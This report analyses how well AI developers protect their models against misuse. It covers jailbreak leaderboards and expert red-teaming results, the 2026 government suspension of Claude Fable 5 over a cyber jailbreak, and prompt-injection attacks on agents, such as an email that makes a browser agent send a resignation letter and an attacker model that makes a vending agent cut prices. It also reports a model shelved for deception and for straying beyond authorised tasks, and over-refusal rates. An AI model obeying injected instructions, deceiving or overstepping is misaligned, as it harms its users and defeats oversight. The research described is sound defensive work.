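Anthropic seems to have used most of the efficiency gain to cut costs. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were more robust, so the company could have used some of the computation it saved for a larger second check. It chose a system that cost far less to run and was perhaps somewhat stronger. A company would make the same choice if it had a target level of protection and wanted to reach it as cheaply as possible. Such a company has good commercial reasons to fund research that reduces computation and false refusals, but weaker reasons to find out what it would take to stop the attackers who still get through.

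## How much protection different developers provide

Tests of competing chatbots in 2026 found large differences in how well companies protected them. In July, someone with the right software could expect to break one leading model for about $58, while the same set of attacks produced no reusable jailbreak for two of its competitors. Customers' demands alone don't explain these differences, because they would lead firms selling similar chatbots at similar prices to protect them about equally well.

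### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the FAR.AI leaderboard that these results come from. The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The testers tried all 1,500 on flagship models from four companies.

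The harmful requests concerned chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Combinations that worked on at least half of a small sample of requests went on to larger tests, ending with 72 requests in each domain. A jailbreak succeeded on a request if it produced a relevant answer with enough detail to act on. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

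| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Someone using this method would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Finding none among 1,000 random combinations shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work, so up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

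People who checked 600 of the automated judges' decisions found that the judges had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have had to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. FAR.AI's counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the split between the companies isn't limited to one release. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index. Gray Swan, another testing company, gives newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap is much smaller than the one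 FAR.AI found, and neither rate is low enough to stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries against Neon and 49 against Astra.

Rankings also change quickly. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Even a single model can change after release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, reports in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57% in early November.

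### What the Minimal Standard requires

A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards if its defences prevent known or easily discovered versions of the listed attacks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already meet this standard, so a company that fails can't attribute the failure to the limits of current science.

Passing proves much less, because the first version leaves out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run on every model and request. It also leaves out AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, and the prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Two of the four flagship models failed to meet the standard, even though it is well below adversarial grade.

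*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for AI systems they buy. That would give companies a commercial reason to meet it even if their other customers didn't care.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported that this time rose from ten minutes for one model to seven hours for a newer one. His team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the rise as a 40-fold increase in expert effort and says it applies to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

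Davies found that one company's latest model took about 30 minutes to break and another's took about five hours, a tenfold difference. The gap within a single model was even larger, with five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. He calls time a rough measure. For example, the attack on the older model took ten minutes because someone else had already done the hard part.

The institute's R² of 0.097 between models' capability and their resistance to attack corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to deliberate investment, such as adding separate classifiers.

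That investment continued in 2026, but the institute's experts kept bypassing safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

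OpenAI put far more effort into looking for weaknesses in the next model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single chip 80 years. Against the initial safeguards, the best attack found this way let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. Four private testing companies also spent more than a month attacking the system. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model any worse at hacking.

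### Why experts broke a model that the toolkit did not

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations in the same month that OpenAI published the institute's results. These findings are compatible because the institute's experts could revise their attacks after each failure, while FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Human skill in choosing attacks was not enough by itself, since FAR.AI's expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Sol.

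OpenAI also gave the institute's experts information that a real attacker wouldn't have: the exact wording of its rules, the safety monitor's reasoning, and immediate notice of what the classifiers had flagged. An attacker without it would presumably need longer, though it is unclear how much longer.

The two groups also tested different versions. Before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported. FAR.AI ran its tests the week after the launch. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

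Finally, the institute's reported successes were all in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's defences are weaker. In the company's own difficult tests, its monitoring system caught about 95% of dangerous activity in biology but only 81% in cybersecurity. Together the results suggest that OpenAI has gone well beyond what ordinary customers need, but its cyber safeguards were still below adversarial grade.

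### Possible reasons for the spread

Customer demand doesn't explain the differences well. Google sells AI to many large businesses with demanding security departments, but its model was far easier to break than Anthropic's. Google is also much richer than Anthropic, so it has more to lose in a lawsuit. If fear of lawsuits were the main motive, Shavell's argument implies that Google would protect strangers more.

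Some customers want fewer safeguards. *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, a marketing piece by Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, advertises that the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Other buyers may start to push for more safeguards now that they can compare products. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index to help buyers choose between models. The index rewards models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the accompanying list of risks.

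Regulation also does little to explain the differences among four American companies subject to mostly the same laws. The US government did restrict access to models from the two that did best, Anthropic and OpenAI, in mid-2026 (Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, respectively), according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. That may have led to some extra protection, but Anthropic had been using its classifiers since May 2025 and OpenAI had used layered defences since July 2025, so much of the work was done before the restrictions.

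Published safety policies have probably had more influence. These set out the protection a company will provide once a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's policy classes GPT-5.6 as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity, so the company had to judge its safeguards sufficient before releasing the model widely. Google and SpaceXAI have published policies too, so having one isn't enough to ensure strong protection.

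The policies may instead affect which dangers companies work on first. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers all started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it and partly because the line between harmless and dangerous requests is clearer there. Gemini and Grok were much better protected against biology requests than against chemical, nuclear or explosives requests. When SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks found by FAR.AI's expert fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

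Comparisons within one company are especially useful because its leaders, customers and legal position stay the same. They suggest that a company can protect a model much better when it decides that a particular harm matters. These decisions also differ widely between companies. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

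Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers have an incentive to play such reports down. A common scale would make that harder. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed one in November. The scale would grade jailbreaks by how much dangerous ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

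The leaders' convictions may explain these priorities, but four companies are too few to show it. A yes-or-no trait assigned to the companies at random would have a one-in-eight chance of separating Anthropic and OpenAI from the other two. With four unrelated traits, the chance that at least one would separate the companies this way is about 41%.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company that chooses to protect strangers can later change its mind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause development even if its competitors continued. Critics cited this decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The decision doesn't seem to have weakened the company's protection against jailbreaks, since Fable 5 did so well in July, but outsiders can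 no longer hold the company to those promises.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Those faults would have harmed paying customers too, so the decision is weak evidence of how much OpenAI will spend to protect people who aren't its customers.

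SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model's successor that rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse when its biological classifiers were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused every request. The full set of safeguards had already blocked these requests, so OpenAI repaired a backup layer whose weakness customers would probably never have noticed.

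Anthropic made a larger sacrifice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A firm that cared only about what most customers want would be unlikely to delay its best products for this reason. Reputation may have played a part, because the announcement came 12 days after the critics' statement and ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The pause is voluntary, and a competitor's popular new model would make it more expensive to continue.

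### Attackers can choose the weakest model

One careful company can provide only limited protection, because an attacker it turns away can try another product. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break, breaking the cheapest of the four models would still cost $58. If SpaceXAI then matched the leaders, the lowest cost would rise to $278. If Google matched them too, the attacker could turn to an open-weight model.

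Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a powerful Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

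A company can fix a weakness for everyone at once if its model runs only on its own servers, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. People who have a copy can also remove its refusal training. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. He expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

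Attackers can get past the protections on even careful firms' closed models. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five messages. No model they tested resisted every attempt, and the highest success rate for the attacks was 88%.

A careful company's protections still have some value. Some attackers will give up after a refusal, and others may attract attention while they try one service after another. The most capable models can also offer help that weaker ones can't. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing a project with the best model and a 6% chance with one that is easy to jailbreak. Perfect protection on the best model would reduce the attacker's chance from 10% to 6%, but its developer can't remove the remaining 6%.

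The benefit of safeguards also shrinks as open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models take six months to match a new closed model, its safeguards can keep that ability from attackers for at most six months. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the closed model during that time to find and fix flaws, although Gleave warns that some hospitals take more than a year to install updates. The delay is worth less in biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to make people resistant to a new virus.

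## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5, its best public model, off the market because of a jailbreak that isn't known to have harmed anyone. This held the company to a stricter standard of jailbreak resistance than it had set for itself. The episode is a rare test of whether a government can create demand for robustness when customers don't.

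### Four days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

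On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat.

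The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to either version without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both versions off for everyone that night.

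On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, it lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

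### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that Amodei had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

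In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the rules didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Outsiders had bypassed part of those safeguards within two days, and nobody could be sure that evening what else they might reach. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said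 on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Officials also trusted the company less than usual because they had recently learned that it had given a foreign firm with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Anthropic had since revoked that access.

One argument for the suspension is that a government can lift it if it proves mistaken, whereas a cyberattack can't be undone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million, and that each day with a serious jailbreak in circulation would cause $5 billion in damage. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 1%. An official who had just received the report and had no analysis of it might well have put the chance higher. But the chance should fall as testers learn more, so this argument supports a pause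 of a few days much better than one of 18 days.

Some harsh critics of the order accept part of the case for it. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a LessWrong post that concluded there had been no jailbreak, still says the White House needs the power to take such a model offline.

### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it named, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

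Several outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had helped the US government renegotiate export controls on hacking software. According to Kahn (2026), she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security experts made a similar argument. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and ran the comparison with other models itself, so this evidence is not fully independent. Still, the government or Amazon can easily check the comparison, and the government lifted the order after reviewing the report with both companies for two weeks.

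Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also claimed that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. That is probably true if the standard is that nobody can find any bypass. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks, a worse failure than the one Amazon reported.

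But officials never proposed to apply the standard to everyone. One told Axios that other models were less dangerous than Mythos, and that any model at least as dangerous would have to go through the government before release. The release of GPT-5.6, after a period of restricted access, suggests that officials either considered it less dangerous than Mythos or had stopped requiring models to have no known jailbreaks.

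### The safety margin

The two sides also disagreed about what a safeguard is for. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For example, if a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and danger begins at 70, blocking only requests above 70 means that a trick that lowers scores by five points lets some dangerous requests through. With the threshold at 40, the same trick lets through only requests that score between 40 and 45, and an attacker would have to lower a score by at least 30 points to get a dangerous request through. The lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 70.

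Fable 5's classifiers aim to stop clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and work that professionals and criminals share, such as developing exploits. The margin around this work includes many milder tasks, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it expects some jailbreaks to succeed there. It placed Amazon's discovery in the margin.

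A wide margin therefore blocks more requests, which gives researchers more jailbreaks to find and report. Anthropic says other public models found the same flaws without any bypass. If a regulator punishes every bypass, regardless of what the user gains from it, a company can reduce its risk of punishment by blocking fewer requests.

### What the safeguards and the fix cost

Before the government stepped in, Anthropic had gone well beyond what its customers wanted. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and spot patterns of misuse, and admitted that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. In September the company introduced a system that uses automated monitoring and retains no data (Kovacs, 2026,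 *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). That could remove much of the problem with customers if the monitoring works as well without stored conversations.

The margin also inconvenienced ordinary users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of an ordinary user's requests triggered the safeguards on cyber, biology and AI research. His figure is a rough impression, but it is 100 times the 0.05% that Anthropic had reported for its second-generation classifiers. At a rate of 5%, a programmer who sends 40 requests a day would trigger the safeguards about twice. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so the programmer gets a weaker answer instead of none.

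The classifier that Anthropic added to satisfy the government blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover attackers who change their technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they were right, the new classifier may have improved security only slightly.

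Moussouris thought it made security worse. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use open-weight or foreign models instead. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

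Anthropic reversed part of the restriction less than three months after the order. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do. Anthropic says the model also produces fewer false refusals than Fable 5 did at launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

There was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity in June, so the government and Anthropic had no common way to settle their argument. CNAS criticised the government for having no established process either. It recommended that officials reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response to match the risk, from a simple patch to cutting off public access.

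After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
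|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

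Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale would have settled the June dispute in favour of the company that drafted it. It could still be right, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get something GPT-5.5 gives freely. But measuring each jailbreak against other available models could understate the danger across the industry. If three companies' models could all give the same dangerous help once jailbroken, and assessors counted the other two as available tools, each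 company could report a capability gain of zero. CNAS's proposed scale also takes into account how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere, and it separately covers whether a jailbreak works during long tasks by AI agents.

The CJS scale was still an early draft at the end of November. The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own common scale that month, so companies were moving towards a shared measure, but no government had committed to using one.

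### Regulation as a source of demand

Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic had built the new classifier, promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic's channel for chemical and biological jailbreaks remained much more restrictive, and attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk doesn't seem to explain it. Government pressure thus led Anthropic to work on the problem that had embarrassed officials, which wasn't necessarily the most dangerous one.

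The suspension also affected one of the better-protected models. Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's comparison, while two competitors' models were easy to break. Those two may have been less dangerous once broken, which would justify treating them differently, but a rule that applies only above Mythos's level of ability gives their developers little reason to improve their protections.

It is unclear how long the pressure will last, partly because its legal basis is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model itself, so the access may not count as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The main alternative is the president's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told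 the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

Anthropic lost its product because someone reported a bypass, although there was no known attack. The threat of a similar loss should lead companies to strengthen their protections, but they could also respond by making bypasses harder to find, or by telling the government less about the ones they know of, which Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned about in Nolan's article. They could also get on better with officials without making their models any harder to break. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

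## Prompt injection and the security of AI agents

Prompt injection harms paying customers, so companies have stronger commercial reasons to stop it than they have to stop any other attack. If customer demand can raise any protection to the adversarial-grade standard, it should raise protection against prompt injection that far.

### Why agents obey strangers

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-designed database receives a customer's name separately from the command that stores it, so a name that looks like a command does nothing. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page it is reading as one long sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but the model has only learned to respect those marks most of the time. George Chalhoub of University College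 London told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". (NIST, the US standards agency, also calls these attacks agent hijacking.)

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's own software devised the attack in a test. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and sends a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

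### Training agents to resist

That software was an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained by trial and error to hijack Atlas. The attacker proposes an attack, sees in a simulator how the agent would respond, including its reasoning, then revises the attack and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports, and OpenAI trained the agent to resist them. Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams.

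OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, which the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it hijacked a defender, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could have scored well by ignoring everything it read. In a set of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84%, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

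Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of the largest training runs OpenAI does after a model's initial training. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and found that the model's normal abilities didn't suffer. Stricter safeguards against jailbreaks, by contrast, tend to block honest customers. No honest customer wants an agent to obey a stranger's email, so a company that trains its models well can improve their security against prompt injection without losing sales.

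### Attack rates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to hidden instructions in the company's automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so failures fell about 18-fold. An outside test by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, found a smaller improvement. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

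Anthropic has also made progress. Digital Applied (2026), citing the company's system card, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model had withstood every other known benchmark, though PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in advertising the strength of its attacks.

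An agent's environment can affect its security as much as the model does. Most attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through the screen, but VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on who is attacking. Suppose a customer's agent reads 50 emails a day, one email in 10,000 is malicious, and OpenAI's test results apply. At the older failure rate of 3.77%, the agent has about a 7% chance of being hijacked each year. At Astra's 0.21%, the chance is about 0.4%, which would probably satisfy most people. But if a criminal sends a company's finance director 100 different malicious emails, the chance that at least one works at the same rate is about 19%, assuming the attempts are independent.

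The criminal could also send one email to a million people. At a success rate of 0.21%, it would hijack about 2,100 agents on average, but the number would probably vary widely from one email to another, because agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same email. Using the same model also helps the developer, who can study an attack on one customer and then protect all the others.

### A perfect score that did not last

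Test results also depend on whether the testers thought of the right attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for this product and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of runs.

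If all 720 of the firm's runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of similar attacks succeed. If repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the runs count as closer to 72 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike the ones the firm tried. Rehberger's attack led the model into danger through steps that looked like a sensible way to finish the user's task, without telling it to do anything harmful. The attack could therefore still have worked on a model that had learned to ignore strangers' instructions.

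### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Developers can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and design the agent so that this does little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, the reader, extracts the facts the program needs from emails and web pages, but it can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks these records against security rules.

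Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in Anna's latest email. The planner writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the contract. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's accounts, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no such step and the reader can't add one. An attacker might still make the reader extract the wrong address. But the software records that the address came from an email, so a rule can require the user's confirmation before the contract is sent there.

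On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do whatever my boss's email asks", because the planner can't see the email. Someone also has to write the security rules, and users who get too many requests for confirmation may approve them without reading them. An email can also still trick the model that reads it into giving a false summary.

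Whether customers should accept this loss depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose each completed task is worth $2 and each hijacking costs $5,000. Completing seven fewer tasks in every 100 costs 14 cents per attempted task, so CaMeL is worthwhile if it prevents at least one hijacking per about 36,000 tasks. A company whose agent makes large payments should accept the loss even if attacks are much rarer, while someone who uses an agent to compare hotels might reasonably refuse.

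### Filters and detectors

A simpler option is to have ordinary code check what the model produces. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a chatbot three secrets and had an automated attacker try to extract them. They tested nine set-ups in runs of up to 500 rounds, with ten attacks per round. Five set-ups used a single defence that relied on a model, such as security rules in the chatbot's instructions or a check on incoming messages, and all five failed within 300 rounds. Two set-ups included a program that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, and these leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

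This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if its exact text appeared in the reply. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The other defences also did better in combination than alone. When the researchers removed the output filter and kept everything else, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the scores were too low for any of it to have been one of the secrets. (Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells a product for checking such defences.)

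In this test, the attacker was the user, and the developer knew exactly which text to protect. A filter can look for a known password, but no list of forbidden text can stop an email agent from sending the wrong message to the wrong person. Rules like CaMeL's, which depend on where data came from and where it is going, suit that problem better.

Companies can also use detectors that try to recognise malicious content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested detectors and other defences for web agents in 21 set-ups, against an attacker that knew how each defence worked and had up to ten tries to adapt to it. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, which is similar to what Nasr and colleagues found for text-based defences. With one detector in place, an unadapted attack succeeded 16% of the time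 on agents that read both the screen and the page's code, but the rate rose to 81% after the attacker adapted.

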